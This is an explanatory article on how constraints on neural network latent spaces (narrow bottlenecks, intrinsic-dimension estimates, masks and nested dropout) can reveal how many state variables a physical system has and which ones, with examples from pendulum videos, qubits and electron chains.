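# Constraining a neural network's latent space to recover physical variables

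## What would it mean for a learned variable to be a physical one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the function's output matches a set of examples. Trained networks can predict how pendulums, planets and flames will move, but what a network learns about a system is usually spread over thousands or millions of tuned numbers, few of which mean anything alone. To extract it, researchers often constrain the network by forcing everything it uses through a handful of internal numbers, switching some of those numbers off, or requiring them to change over time in a simple way. The resulting numbers sometimes resemble quantities a physicist would name, such as an angle or a frequency. Whether they are those quantities depends on how close a match one requires.

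### A pendulum on film

The example comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*. A camera films a swinging pendulum. One colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds 49,152 numbers. A physicist needs two: the angle θ of the rod and its angular velocity ω. These are *state variables*, quantities that change in time and that together fix the system's future. Without friction they obey

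dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = −k sin θ,

where k is the strength of gravity divided by the length of the rod. The number k is a *physical parameter*. It stays constant while one pendulum swings and differs between a long pendulum and a short one.

A single frame shows where the rod is but not which way it is moving. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) tested this with videos of a real pendulum. They trained a network on the videos, then trained small models, called probes, to predict the angle and velocity from the network's internal numbers. With one frame as input, the error on the angle was already as low as it would get, but the error on the velocity stayed large until the network received two frames.

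Suppose the input is a pair of consecutive frames, 98,304 numbers in total. An *encoder*, the front part of the network, turns them into a few *latent variables*, whose possible values make up the *latent space*. A *decoder* turns the latent variables into an output. If the network is trained to reproduce its input, the encoder and decoder together are an *autoencoder*. The network can also be trained to predict the next frames instead. The layer that holds the latent variables is called a *bottleneck* if it is narrow, because all the information the decoder uses has to pass through it.

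Latent variables can also represent parameters. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020) gave a network called SciNet a series of positions of a simulated damped pendulum and a later time, and trained it to output the position at that time. Two of its latent variables came to hold the frequency and the damping factor. Both are fixed for a given pendulum, unlike θ and ω, which change as it swings.

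### Why good prediction does not select coordinates

Imagine that training has gone perfectly. The encoder E turns each pair of frames x into exactly (θ, ω), and the decoder D draws the right frames from them. Now take any smooth function h that has a smooth inverse, and build a second network. Its encoder computes h(E(x)). Its decoder first applies the inverse of h and then does what D did. The output is

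D(h⁻¹(h(E(x)))) = D(E(x)),

the same as before, down to the last pixel. The latent variables are now z = h(θ, ω), which may look nothing like an angle and a velocity. If the network also steps forward in time inside the latent space, with a function F, the second network uses h∘F∘h⁻¹ (undo h, take the step, apply h again) and its forecasts are identical too. No measurement of predictive accuracy can tell the two networks apart.

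A change of variables like h, which keeps all the information and alters only the coordinates, is a *reparametrisation*. Fixing the distribution of the latent variables in advance, as many models do, is not enough to rule it out. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) points out that some transformations change the individual values but not their distribution, and the decoder can include such a transformation as its first operation. This ambiguity also appears in practice. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model from scratch more than once on gene activity data. The clusters were similar each time, but the distances between them changed significantly.

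In practice, a network's limited size and its training procedure make some choices of h more likely than others, and some reparametrisations are so contorted that no practical decoder could undo them. But this preference comes from the architecture and training, and nothing about the pendulum guarantees that it leads to θ and ω. A deliberate constraint also favours some choices of h over others, and it remains an open question whether those are the physical ones.

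The equations of motion change along with the coordinates. Write s for the physical state and f for its law, so that ds/dt = f(s). The chain rule then gives, for z = h(s),

dz/dt = J(s) f(s), with s = h⁻¹(z),

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of h. Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, prove the rule for the map in the opposite direction and draw the consequence: the transformed variables always obey some equation of their own, so finding an equation that fits the latent variables puts no limit on h.

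It helps to see this with the pendulum. Take swings that never go over the top, so that θ is an ordinary number, and choose the unit of time so that k = 1. Now rotate the pair (θ, ω) by 45 degrees:

u = (θ + ω)/√2, v = (ω − θ)/√2.

Going back is easy, since θ = (u − v)/√2 and ω = (u + v)/√2. The matrix J is just the rotation, and the rule gives

du/dt = (u + v)/2 − (1/√2) sin((u − v)/√2),
dv/dt = −(u + v)/2 − (1/√2) sin((u − v)/√2).

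These two equations predict the motion exactly as well as the original pair, but they are longer and the sine appears twice, which is a reason to prefer θ and ω. For small swings, however, sin x is close to x, and the equations reduce to du/dt = v and dv/dt = −u, which have the same form as dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −θ. (For a small swing, u is the angle an eighth of a period later.) Accuracy and simplicity therefore give no reason for a network trained only on small swings to learn θ rather than u.

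This also happens outside the small-swing approximation. Trenta and colleagues construct a two-variable system with cubic terms whose equations have six terms in total, and show that the equations for the sum and difference of the variables also have six terms in total.

### Grades of agreement

"The network found the angle" can therefore mean several things, some much stronger than others. The table lists five grades from weakest to strongest, and each implies the ones above it.

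| Grade | Relation between latent variables z and physical variables s | Pendulum example |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | z and s have equally many components | two latent variables, whatever they hold |
| Same information | z = h(s), with h smooth and smoothly invertible | (ω + c)·cos θ and (ω + c)·sin θ, for a large enough constant c |
| Affine | z = As + b, with A an invertible matrix | the mixture (u, v) |
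| Reordering and rescaling | each component of z is one component of s times a non-zero constant | (3ω, −2θ) |
| Same units | as above, with every constant equal to 1 | θ in radians, ω in radians per second |

Matching the number of latent variables to the number of physical degrees of freedom is meaningful only if the decoder is smooth. A single real number has infinitely many digits, so without smoothness one latent variable could hold θ in its odd decimal places and ω in its even ones. Iten and colleagues therefore require a smooth decoder, and they prove that under this condition the smallest sufficient number of latent variables equals the number of degrees of freedom in the data.

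Martini and colleagues' network appears to reach the *same information* grade. A pendulum that goes over the top comes back to the same angle, so its states form a cylinder, which can be flattened into a ring. In the two-dimensional latent space, the angle appeared as the direction from the centre and the velocity as the distance from it, up to a rotation, a change of scale and some local distortion. Someone who knows to use polar coordinates can therefore read off both quantities, but neither latent variable is itself an angle or a velocity.

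The grade also implicitly requires z to depend only on the state. A latent variable that changes when a passing cloud dims the light from a window does not meet this condition. *Physics from Video* (2026) calls the condition "state consistency" and builds its theory on it, but acknowledges that it is hard to verify from raw pixels.

The table's categories don't determine whether each latent variable tracks a single quantity. A latent variable equal to θ + θ³ tracks only the angle, on a nonlinear scale, so its relation to θ is not affine. The mixture (u, v) is affine, but each component blends two quantities. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) distinguishes two definitions. "Subspace identifiability" requires an invertible map between the whole sets of latent and true variables. "Component-wise identifiability" requires each latent variable to match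 a single true one, after reordering and possibly through a nonlinear function. A representation is usually called *disentangled* when each latent variable tracks only one underlying factor.

*Same units* is the most demanding grade, because a video records position in pixels and time in frames. The camera's frame rate supplies the seconds, and the form of the law can supply the radians. *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the latent variable has to obey the pendulum equation with its sine, and the videos have enough variety of motion, the variable is determined up to a change of sign and shifts by whole turns. For a spring whose force has a cubic term, the form of the law doesn't fix the scale, so somebody has to measure a real displacement. Other quantities can't be recovered from the motion at all. The mass of the bob,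 for example, cancels from the equation for a frictionless pendulum. If a latent variable did track mass across such videos, it would have to depend on something else, such as the size of the bob in the picture.

### The case of the two energies

Textbook quantities can fail these grades as well. Chen and colleagues remark that the kinetic and potential energies of the arm could serve as an alternative set of state variables for the pendulum. It is a natural thought. There are two energies, both are physical, and both have standard names. For a bob of mass m on a light rod of length ℓ, with g for the strength of gravity, they are

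K = ½mℓ²ω², V = mgℓ(1 − cos θ).

The pair passes *same number* and fails *same information*. Squaring removes the sign of ω, and the cosine takes the same value at θ and −θ. At a given speed, a rod 20 degrees to the left or right, rising or falling, therefore has the same pair (K, V) in all four states. The four states merge into two at a turning point or at the very bottom. K and V alone don't determine on which side a decoder should draw the rod.

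The two energies at one moment do not determine their values at the next. The potential energy changes at the rate mgℓ ω sin θ, which is positive while the rod climbs and negative while it falls, so the same two energies can lead to two different pairs a moment later. Recording which side the rod is on and which way it is moving would restore the missing information, but the map from angle and angular velocity to the energies would still not have a smooth inverse everywhere. The determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is proportional to ω sin θ, which vanishes at every turning point and every time the rod passes the bottom. The energies therefore work as coordinates only within a quarter of a swing. Chen and colleagues' video experiments do not depend on the remark, so these problems do not affect them.

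The example also shows the weakness of a common kind of evidence. A quantity can be read from the latent variables without being one of them or being able to replace them. Martini and colleagues coloured their latent space by energy and found, as they expected, that kinetic energy followed the radius and potential energy followed the direction. Any latent space that holds the full state will pass this check, because both energies are functions of the state. The informative test is whether the latent variables can be recovered from K and V, and they cannot.

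### A name is a claim

This matters for interpretability, the study of what the internal quantities of a trained network represent. Labeling a latent variable "angular velocity" implies that raising it while holding the others fixed increases the pendulum's angular velocity without changing its angle. That is false if the variable is u, because raising u by 0.1 adds about 0.07 to both the angle and the velocity. A physical label also implies that the coefficients in a fitted equation are physical constants. But for the spring with the cubic force, stretching the latent variable by a factor of 2 divides the cubic coefficient by 4, and the equation fits just as well.

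Trenta and colleagues trained several methods on images of two independent pendulums. One established method, an autoencoder that fits short equations to its latent variables, produced only one variable that correlated with a pendulum. An analyst who labelled the variables as two angles because there were two pendulums would have mislabelled one.

They could catch the failure because they knew the true angles. Martini and colleagues note that this check is unavailable when nobody knows the right physical coordinates beforehand, which is when a discovery would be worth most. For every method that constrains a latent space, it therefore remains an open question which of the many equally predictive descriptions the constraint selects, and how anyone could find out whether that description comes from the system or from the constraint.

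## How can a narrow layer show how many variables a system has?

A reparametrisation can turn an angle and a velocity into many other pairs of numbers, but not into one number or three, because a smooth map with a smooth inverse has as many outputs as inputs. The number of variables is therefore the easiest thing to learn about a system from a network, since it doesn't depend on which coordinates training produced. The obvious way to measure it is to train the same network several times, with one latent variable in the bottleneck, then two, then three, and see where the error stops falling.

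### Observation, question, answer

Iten and colleagues modelled SciNet on a simplified picture of a physicist's work, in which the physicist watches an experiment, writes down a few numbers and later answers questions from those numbers alone. The encoder E takes an observation o, which is a list of measured values, and computes the latent variables r = E(o). The decoder D takes these variables and a question q, also a list of numbers, and computes the answer a = D(r, q). Each training example consists of an observation, a question and the correct answer. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together until D(E(o), q) is close to the correct answer.

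The encoder never receives the question, so the latent variables must hold enough information to answer any of the questions. Suppose a particle moves at constant speed v from a starting position x₀. The observation lists its positions over the first few seconds, the question is a later time t, and the answer is x₀ + vt. Two latent variables are enough, no matter how many positions the observation lists.

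Unlike an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its entire input, SciNet only has to answer questions about the system. The number of latent variables it needs therefore depends on the questions as well as on the system.

### Two numbers for one qubit, six for two

Iten and colleagues tested the counting idea on qubits. A qubit is the simplest quantum system, and measuring it has two possible outcomes. Quantum theory describes a pure state (the most completely specified kind) of n qubits with 2ⁿ complex numbers, or 2 × 2ⁿ real numbers. The probabilities must add up to 1, which removes one real number. Multiplying all the complex numbers by a common phase changes no measurement, which removes another. That leaves 2 × 2ⁿ − 2 real numbers, which is two for one qubit and six for two qubits.

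The researchers built none of this theory into SciNet's architecture. They simulated a laboratory with one device that prepares states and another that measures them. The observation was the probability of outcome 0 in each of several fixed, randomly chosen measurements, 10 for one qubit and 30 for two. The question described another measurement, and the answer was the probability that it would give outcome 0 on the same state. They trained networks with zero to five latent variables for one qubit and zero to nine for two. The error fell as the number of latent variables rose to two for one qubit and six for two qubits, then nearly levelled off.

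For each width they trained three networks from different random starting points and kept the best. This makes sense for testing whether a width can suffice, because one success is enough to show that it can. Failure is weaker evidence, because a high error with five latent variables may mean either that five are too few or that training missed a good solution.

They also tried measurements that could not determine the state, taken from a restricted family built from real-valued combinations of only two or three basis states. The error then stayed high at every width. Plotting error against width can therefore show whether the layer is too narrow or the data are too poor, because widening the layer helps only if it is too narrow. With two qubits, using three basis states instead of two lowered the error and raised the number of latent variables the network needed. A weak decoder could also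 cause a high error, but that is unlikely here because the same architecture did well on the complete measurements.

### One number for a collision

The dependence on the question is clearest in Iten and colleagues' collision experiment. A small body at the end of a rod of length r = 1 metre circles a fixed point until a free particle hits it and flies off. The observation consists of five timed positions of each body before the impact, with about a centimetre of random noise. The question consists of five timed positions of the free particle after the impact and a later time, at which the network must predict the rotating body's position.

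The total angular momentum before the collision is

J = m₁r²ω − r m₂vₓ,

where m₁ and ω are the mass and angular velocity of the rotating body, m₂ is the mass of the free particle and vₓ is its velocity at right angles to the rod at the moment of impact. The collision leaves J unchanged. The question already contains the free particle's new velocity vₓ′, so the rotating body's new angular velocity follows from J alone:

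ω′ = (J + r m₂vₓ′)/(m₁r²).

With a single latent variable, SciNet predicted the position with an error below 4% of the rod's length, and that variable tracked J. The researchers had fixed the width at one in advance, so the experiment shows that one variable is enough, but not that a search over widths would have stopped at one.

The observations vary in several ways, including the rod's angular velocity and the free particle's velocity and starting point. An autoencoder would have needed latent variables for all of these. SciNet needed one latent variable because the questions concerned only the rotating body after the impact. A question about where the free particle had started would have required more.

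A width of one also limits the ambiguity about what the network has learned. If a single latent variable holds the information in J and nothing else, the only remaining ambiguity is that its scale may be stretched or flipped. Mixtures of the kind that turned θ into u need at least two variables.

### Why fewer variables cannot suffice

For the general case, Iten and colleagues define a data set as having dimension at least n if it contains a smooth n-dimensional patch of observations and the answers to some finite list of questions q₁, …, qₖ together identify each observation in the patch. The answers must depend smoothly on the observation, and the observation on the answers. Their proposition is that if the data have dimension at least n, any latent representation from which a smooth decoder answers every question correctly has at least n variables.

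The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that m latent variables suffice, with m smaller than n. With the k questions fixed, the decoder is a smooth map from the m latent variables to a list of k answers. Since the decoder is always right, its outputs must include the correct list for every observation in the patch, and these lists fill an n-dimensional region. Sard's theorem implies that a smooth map from fewer than n dimensions covers only a set of zero volume in that region. A smooth curve, for example, has no area and so can't pass through every point of a square. The decoder therefore misses some correct answers, which contradicts the assumption.

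The trick of storing two quantities in alternate digits of one number showed why the decoder has to be smooth. Continuity alone is not enough, because some continuous curves, known since 1890, turn infinitely often and pass through every point of a square. A smooth decoder can't follow such a curve exactly, but it could follow one with many turns that passes close to every point. The proposition rules out zero error but doesn't establish how large the error must be. How sharply the error drops at the right width depends on how abruptly the trained decoder can turn.

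In the special case of an autoencoder, the researchers also prove that the bound is attainable. If d independent factors generate the data through a smooth function, d latent variables suffice. Their proof uses an encoder that maps each observation to one set of factors that could have produced it. The proof allows this encoder to jump between distant values when the observation changes slightly, which a neural network's encoder can't do.

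### A circle does not fit on a line

This matters for angles, for example. The directions 359° and 1° are neighbours, so a camera would record nearly the same picture for both, and a continuous encoder must give those pictures nearly equal latent values. As the direction goes once round the circle, a single latent variable must therefore return to its starting value. It takes most of its values at least twice as it moves away and comes back, so different directions share a latent value and the decoder cannot draw them all correctly.

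*Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) gives the general condition for a continuous encoder and decoder to reproduce the data perfectly. The whole shape formed by the data must fit, without tearing or crossing itself, into a space with as many dimensions as there are latent variables. Some shapes need more latent variables than the data have degrees of freedom.

| Data | Shape | Degrees of freedom | Latent variables for perfect reproduction |
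|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a bead on a straight wire | Line segment | 1 | 1 |
| Direction of a clock hand | Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Angle and velocity of a pendulum that can go over the top | Cylinder | 2 | 2 |
| Directions of two independent clock hands | Torus | 2 | 3 |
| Pure state of one qubit | Sphere | 2 | 3 |

Two latent variables are enough for the pendulum because its cylinder of states can be flattened into a ring, as happened in Martini and colleagues' latent space. The sphere of states for a single qubit can't be flattened this way, which is why Iten and colleagues saw a further small improvement when they went from two latent variables to three. They attribute the improvement to the cyclic coordinate that any two-variable description of the state contains, and suspect the same effect between six and seven variables for two qubits.

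On a circle of radius 1, a continuous encoder with one latent variable leads to an error of at least 1 at some point, however it is trained. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that the encoder gives the same value to some pair of opposite points, which are a distance of 2 apart. The decoder has one output for both, so it misses at least one of them by 1 or more. Kvalheim and Sontag use the same argument on higher-dimensional spheres to prove another lower bound on the number of variables. If there are fewer latent variables than dimensions in the data, the worst-case error of every continuous encoder and decoder stays above some fixed positive amount. This bound requires a continuous encoder instead of a smooth decoder.

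Training usually minimises the average error, however, and Kvalheim and Sontag prove that one latent variable per degree of freedom can make that error arbitrarily small for any compact shape. On the circle, the encoder's output can increase steadily almost all the way round and then return to its starting value over a very short arc. They trained a network that does this, on points that move around a circle according to dθ/dt = sin 2θ. Its single latent variable was one-to-one for angles between about 0.014 and 2π − 0.014 radians, so the tear, where the output returns, occupied less than half a percent of the circle. Away from the tear, the network reproduced both the points and their motion almost perfectly. The motion was wrong at the tear, where the point θ = 0 is at rest in the true system but moves under the equation that the network learned for its latent variable.

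The result of a search over widths can therefore depend on which error the researcher plots. For this system, the average error gives one variable and the worst-case error gives two. Both counts are correct, because one variable can describe any small stretch of the circle, but describing the whole circle without a break takes two.

### Counting variables in video

The networks that processed qubit measurements had inputs of a few dozen numbers. The direct search fails for video, which has tens of thousands of numbers per frame. When Chen and colleagues narrowed the bottleneck step by step, prediction failed while the layer still had more variables than the system's physics requires. This is consistent with the proposition, which sets a minimum but does not guarantee that training will reach it. A likely reason for the failure is that a single narrow layer forces the network to learn to read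 images and compress the motion at the same time.

They therefore split the work into two stages. In the first, they trained a network with a wider bottleneck to predict the next frames, then estimated the intrinsic dimension of the latent vectors in that layer, meaning the smallest number of independent variables that describes all of them. In the second, they trained another autoencoder to compress those vectors into that many numbers.

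The estimate works because the latent vectors don't fill the wide layer. If they come from films of a pendulum, they should lie on a curved two-dimensional sheet inside it. A small patch of the sheet is nearly flat, and the distances between nearby points depend on the sheet's dimension. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by eight in a volume. In general, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^m, where m is the dimension.

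Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turn this into a formula. Let T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ be the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The estimate at that point is

m̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with the sum running from j = 1 to k − 1.

Suppose points are spread evenly in m dimensions, and T is the distance from one point to a random neighbour within distance Tₖ. Then (T/Tₖ)^m is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average of ln(Tₖ/T) is 1/m. The reciprocal of that average is the dimension.

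If a point's five nearest neighbours lie at distances 1.0, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4, the four logarithms are ln(2.4/1.0) = 0.875, ln(2.4/1.4) = 0.539, ln(2.4/1.7) = 0.345 and ln(2.4/2.0) = 0.182. Their average is 0.485, and 1/0.485 is about 2.06, so the neighbourhood looks like a surface. If the distances were 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.4, which are roughly evenly spaced, the average would be 0.905 and the estimate about 1.1, which suggests a line.

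One point with five neighbours is weak evidence, so in practice the estimate is an average over many points. With few neighbours, the formula gives too high a result, by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2) on average, where k is the number of neighbours. That is a third too high for five neighbours and about 6% too high for twenty, but dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 corrects it. With many neighbours, the neighbourhood is so large that the sheet within it is no longer flat or evenly covered. Levina and Bickel compared their estimator with two others on simulated and real data and found that theirs performed best overall.

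Columbia Engineering reports an estimate of 2.05 variables for the single pendulum, which has two. A double pendulum with rigid arms has four variables, two angles and two angular velocities, and Chen and colleagues obtained 4. If one part can also stretch, its length and that length's rate of change bring the total to six, and they obtained 6.

The whole numbers look more precise than the measurements behind them because Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even integer. Columbia Engineering describes the method as correct to within 1 for the known systems. If the true number is even and the raw estimate is off by less than 1, this rounding always gives the right answer, so an estimate of 4.9 for a system with four variables would be rounded to 4. Rounding to even numbers also assumes that every position has a velocity to go with it. That holds for pendulums, but a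 pendulum that a motor pushes back and forth needs a third variable for the phase of the motor. For a system such as a flame, where nobody knows the number beforehand, the raw estimate is more informative than the rounded one.

The estimate also depends on how varied the experiments are, because the estimator measures only the recorded data, not everything the system could do. Suppose someone films a frictionless pendulum and always releases it from the same height. Its angle and velocity then trace the same closed loop, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, although the pendulum has two state variables. A second autoencoder with one latent variable would have to cut the loop to fit it on a line. Filming pendulums of different lengths would instead add a dimension for the length.

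### A chain of electrons

*Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States* (Frohnert, Koridon and Polla, 2025) provides an unusually clean test, because theory gives the correct number of variables for each system in a series. The paper studies the Fermi–Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the L sites of a chain and repel each other when two occupy the same site. Each site has its own potential, which makes it more or less attractive to electrons. For 100,000 random choices of the potentials, the researchers calculated the ground state, the state of lowest energy. They described each ground state with three averages per site: the density of electrons, how often two electrons share the site, and a measure of hopping to the next site.

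They then trained autoencoders on these 3L numbers for even chain lengths L from 4 to 14, with bottlenecks of L − 3 to L + 2 latent variables. They trained three networks for each combination. At every length, the error dropped sharply at L − 1 latent variables and then stayed level. A 14-site chain, for instance, needs 13 latent variables to reproduce its 42 numbers.

Although there are L potentials, the ground state depends on only L − 1 variables, the independent differences between them. Adding the same constant to every potential changes the energy of all states with a fixed number of electrons by the same amount, so the ground state stays the same. The autoencoders were given neither the potentials nor the fact that only their differences matter.

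The threshold might still have depended on the choice of those three averages, so Frohnert and colleagues repeated the test with a much larger description. It contains all correlations between pairs of electrons and grows as L⁴, reaching 4,096 numbers for eight sites. The threshold again appeared at L − 1, with a small deviation for eight sites that they attribute to limited training data.

Their study also offers a way to detect a layer that is too wide, which reconstruction error alone does not reveal. After training, they used the decoder to find ground states for new potentials by searching the latent space for the point with the lowest energy. The search worked best with L − 1 latent variables. With more, the autoencoder still reproduced its data well, but the search moved along the extra directions, which corresponded to no real states. For 14 sites and the widest layer, every search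 ended outside the region the researchers had allowed.

The training included penalties to keep the latent vectors within a fixed radius, spread them out and make the network smooth. For a six-site chain with five latent variables, removing all the penalties left the reconstruction error at a similar size. Replacing the network with a linear encoder and decoder of the same width made the error about a hundred times larger. The ground states lie on a curved surface, so a linear method would need more than L − 1 variables to reproduce them as accurately. The researchers tested only one width, so the comparison doesn't directly show that the threshold would still appear without the penalties.

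The shape formed by the latent vectors matters in this system too. For chains of five sites with four electrons and seven sites with eight electrons, the vectors formed a ring instead of a filled ball. The reconstruction was somewhat worse, although the drop at L − 1 remained. Without any potential, these chains have two ground states of equal energy. A very weak potential selects a combination of the two, cos φ times one plus sin φ times the other, and the angle φ runs around a circle.

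All the runs kept the strength of the repulsion fixed. Frohnert and colleagues expect that varying it would add one latent variable, a prediction that further training could test.

### The right number of unknown variables

Knowing the correct number of variables does not identify them. In the six-site chain, five latent variables carry the information in the five differences between potentials, but Frohnert and colleagues report that the learned representation cannot be reduced to the potential or to the density alone. The encoder responded most strongly to the density and to shared occupation of a site, and much less to hopping. Each latent variable combined these quantities from several sites.

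Little in the training favoured one orientation of the latent variables over another. Rotating all five together is a reparametrisation, so it leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. The penalties on radius and spacing don't change either, because they depend only on lengths and distances in the latent space. Only the very weak smoothness penalty could favour one orientation, and nothing connects that orientation to a physical quantity. The latent vectors fill a ball because of the penalties.

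The second autoencoder in the video experiments can also encode mixtures of the physical variables. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, the journal version of their study, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore claim to identify only "candidate sets of state variables". For the rigid double pendulum, the estimated number of variables would be four whether the layer held the two angles and their velocities or four mixtures of them.

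## What do masks and sparsity penalties do to latent variables?

Frohnert and colleagues' five latent variables could rotate freely because training treated all five alike. One way to remove that freedom is to treat them differently, such as by switching some off during training or penalizing the network for each one it uses. A *mask* is a vector of numbers from zero to one that multiplies the variables, so a zero switches a variable off. Researchers also use the word for two techniques that act on a network's input, not its latent variables.

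### Masks on the input

A *masked autoencoder* receives an input with some parts hidden and learns to predict them from the rest. *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses what such a network learns when it has a single latent variable. In the paper's data, every measurement is the sum of a shared signal and independent noise, and some measurements are much noisier than others. An ordinary linear autoencoder stores the combination of measurements with the largest variance. A masked one can't use a hidden measurement to predict itself, so only covariance between different measurements improves its predictions, however large their individual variances are.

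Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both record a signal of variance 1, each with added noise of variance 0.1, while x₃ comes from a broken sensor and is pure noise of variance 4. With one latent variable, the ordinary autoencoder stores x₃, because x₃ accounts for 4 units of variance and the best combination of x₁ and x₂ accounts for only 2.1. The masked autoencoder stores the shared signal, because x₃ neither helps predict the other two measurements nor can be predicted from them. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove a more general result: under suitable noise, the masked linear autoencoder recovers the signal's direction once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of measurements, while the ordinary one fails at every fixed multiple. Their analysis also predicts that drawing new masks each time a sample is used, instead of reusing one mask per sample, reduces the number of samples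 needed.

Hiding parts of the input can keep irrelevant information out of the latent variables, but it doesn't determine their coordinates. When there are several latent variables, they can be reparametrised without changing the predictions for the hidden parts.

Another technique removes inputs permanently. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells tens of kilometres wide, which is too coarse for clouds, so some of them use a neural network to estimate how much clouds heat and moisten each cell. *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez et al., 2024) introduces a method called PCMasking for such networks. The 94 inputs are the temperature, humidity and north–south wind at 30 heights, plus four values such as surface pressure. Training starts with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights in the first layer. The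 researchers then measure how strongly each input feeds into the network, multiply every input whose strength is below a threshold by zero, and continue training without the penalty.

Standard networks had linked temperatures high in the atmosphere to heating far below. The masked networks dropped these links and still predicted about as well. Because each input already has a name, the mask shows which temperatures a given heating rate depends on. For the same reason, the method can't discover a new variable. If the relevant quantity is a combination of ten temperatures, the mask keeps all ten, and the combination stays hidden in the later layers.

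The mask alone doesn't show that the surviving inputs are "physical drivers", as Kühbacher and colleagues call them, because neighbouring heights have similar temperatures and a network may be able to use either. As further evidence, they report that the masks gave results similar to those of a separate method for finding causes, which needs more computation, and kept no inputs for moistening in the stratosphere, where the air is cold and dry.

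### Switching latent variables off from the end

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, apply the mask to the latent variables z₁, …, z_K themselves. For each training example they draw a random number b between 1 and K, set all latent variables after the b-th to zero, and measure how well the decoder reproduces the input from the rest. Training minimises the average

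C = p(1)C₁ + p(2)C₂ + … + p(K)C_K,

where p(b) is the probability of drawing b, and C_b is the reconstruction error when only the first b variables are on.

With three latent variables and equal probabilities, z₁ is on in every draw, z₂ in two thirds of them and z₃ in one third. Information stored in z₃ is missing from most draws, so moving the most useful information to z₁ lowers the average error. Whenever z₂ is on, z₁ is on too, so z₂ is most useful when it stores what z₁ leaves out. Swapping two latent variables therefore raises the loss, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder it leaves the loss unchanged.

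For linear networks, this identifies the latent variables almost completely. The first *principal component* of a data set is the combination of measurements with the largest variance, and each later component is the combination with the largest variance in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. An ordinary linear autoencoder with K latent variables finds the space that the first K components span, but not the components themselves. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* that this is because a linear reparametrisation leaves the error unchanged.

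Nested dropout removes this freedom because the first b principal components give the lowest possible error for every b. A network that minimises the average must therefore minimise each C_b. To minimise C₁, z₁ must carry the first component. To minimise C₂ as well, z₁ and z₂ together must reproduce the first two components. Since z₁ already supplies the first, z₂ must add exactly the second. The same applies to every later variable, provided no two components have equal variance. Only the scale of each variable is still free to vary, since the encoder can double a variable and the decoder can halve it. Rippel and colleagues fix the scale too by requiring the columns of the decoder matrix to be perpendicular and of length 1, which leaves only the signs undetermined.

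In a deep network, training still favours an order among the latent variables, but it no longer determines them uniquely. For example, the encoder can multiply z₂ by 1 + z₁², and the decoder, which also receives z₁, can divide by the same factor. When z₂ is off, it is zero with or without this rescaling, so every C_b stays the same.

Training may also stop before it reaches the right axes, even in the linear case. Bao and colleagues studied nested dropout and a related method that penalises the squared weights of each latent variable by a different amount. The amounts must differ because rotating the latent space doesn't change an equal penalty. Under both methods, the network quickly found the right space and then rotated very slowly towards the principal components. The reconstruction error barely changed during the rotation, so someone who stops training when the error levels off may get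 arbitrary axes, even though both methods guarantee the correct ones when fully trained.

For the unequal penalties, Bao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature of the loss at its minimum. Ordinary gradient descent converges more slowly as this ratio grows. The ratio is at least 583 for ten components with variances 10, 9, …, 1, and at least 6,173 for twenty components with variances 20, 19, …, 1. They also propose a training rule with an extra term that rotates the latent space directly, and it reached the components much faster.

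Another difficulty with nested dropout is that it rarely uses the later variables. Rippel and colleagues chose a distribution in which the probability of keeping exactly b variables shrinks by a constant factor each time b increases by one. With a factor of 0.9, about 0.5% of draws include more than 50 variables, and about 3 in 100,000 include the hundredth. They therefore train the variables in sequence and freeze each one once it has converged.

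### One disk at a time

*Information-Ordered Bottlenecks for Adaptive Semantic Compression* (Ho, Zhao and Wandelt, 2023) generalises nested dropout. An *information-ordered bottleneck* is a layer trained on a weighted sum of the errors at all widths, from zero latent variables up to the maximum. In one version, the weights are equal and every training step computes the whole sum instead of sampling one width. A single network then gives the entire curve of error against width, whereas Iten and colleagues had to train separate networks to get it.

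The researchers tested this on 32 by 32 pixel images of one to four white disks on a black background. Each disk is described by three independent quantities (horizontal position, vertical position and radius), so an image with n disks has 3n. They generated 10,000 images for each number of disks and trained autoencoders with up to 16 latent variables. As they switched on the latent variables for a two-disk image, the disks appeared one after the other, the first complete at about three variables and the second at about six. The error levelled off at six variables, at about 10% of the variance in the images. With principal components, the image instead started as a blur and gradually sharpened.

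Ho and colleagues estimated the number of variables by adding latent variables until the improvement was no longer statistically significant. They compared the results with those of other estimators applied to the images.

| Estimate | 1 disk | 2 disks | 3 disks | 4 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number of variables | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Ordered bottleneck, equal weights | 3 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Ordered bottleneck, shrinking weights | 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
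| Distances to the two nearest neighbours | 5.3 | 13.6 | 16.3 | 21.4 |
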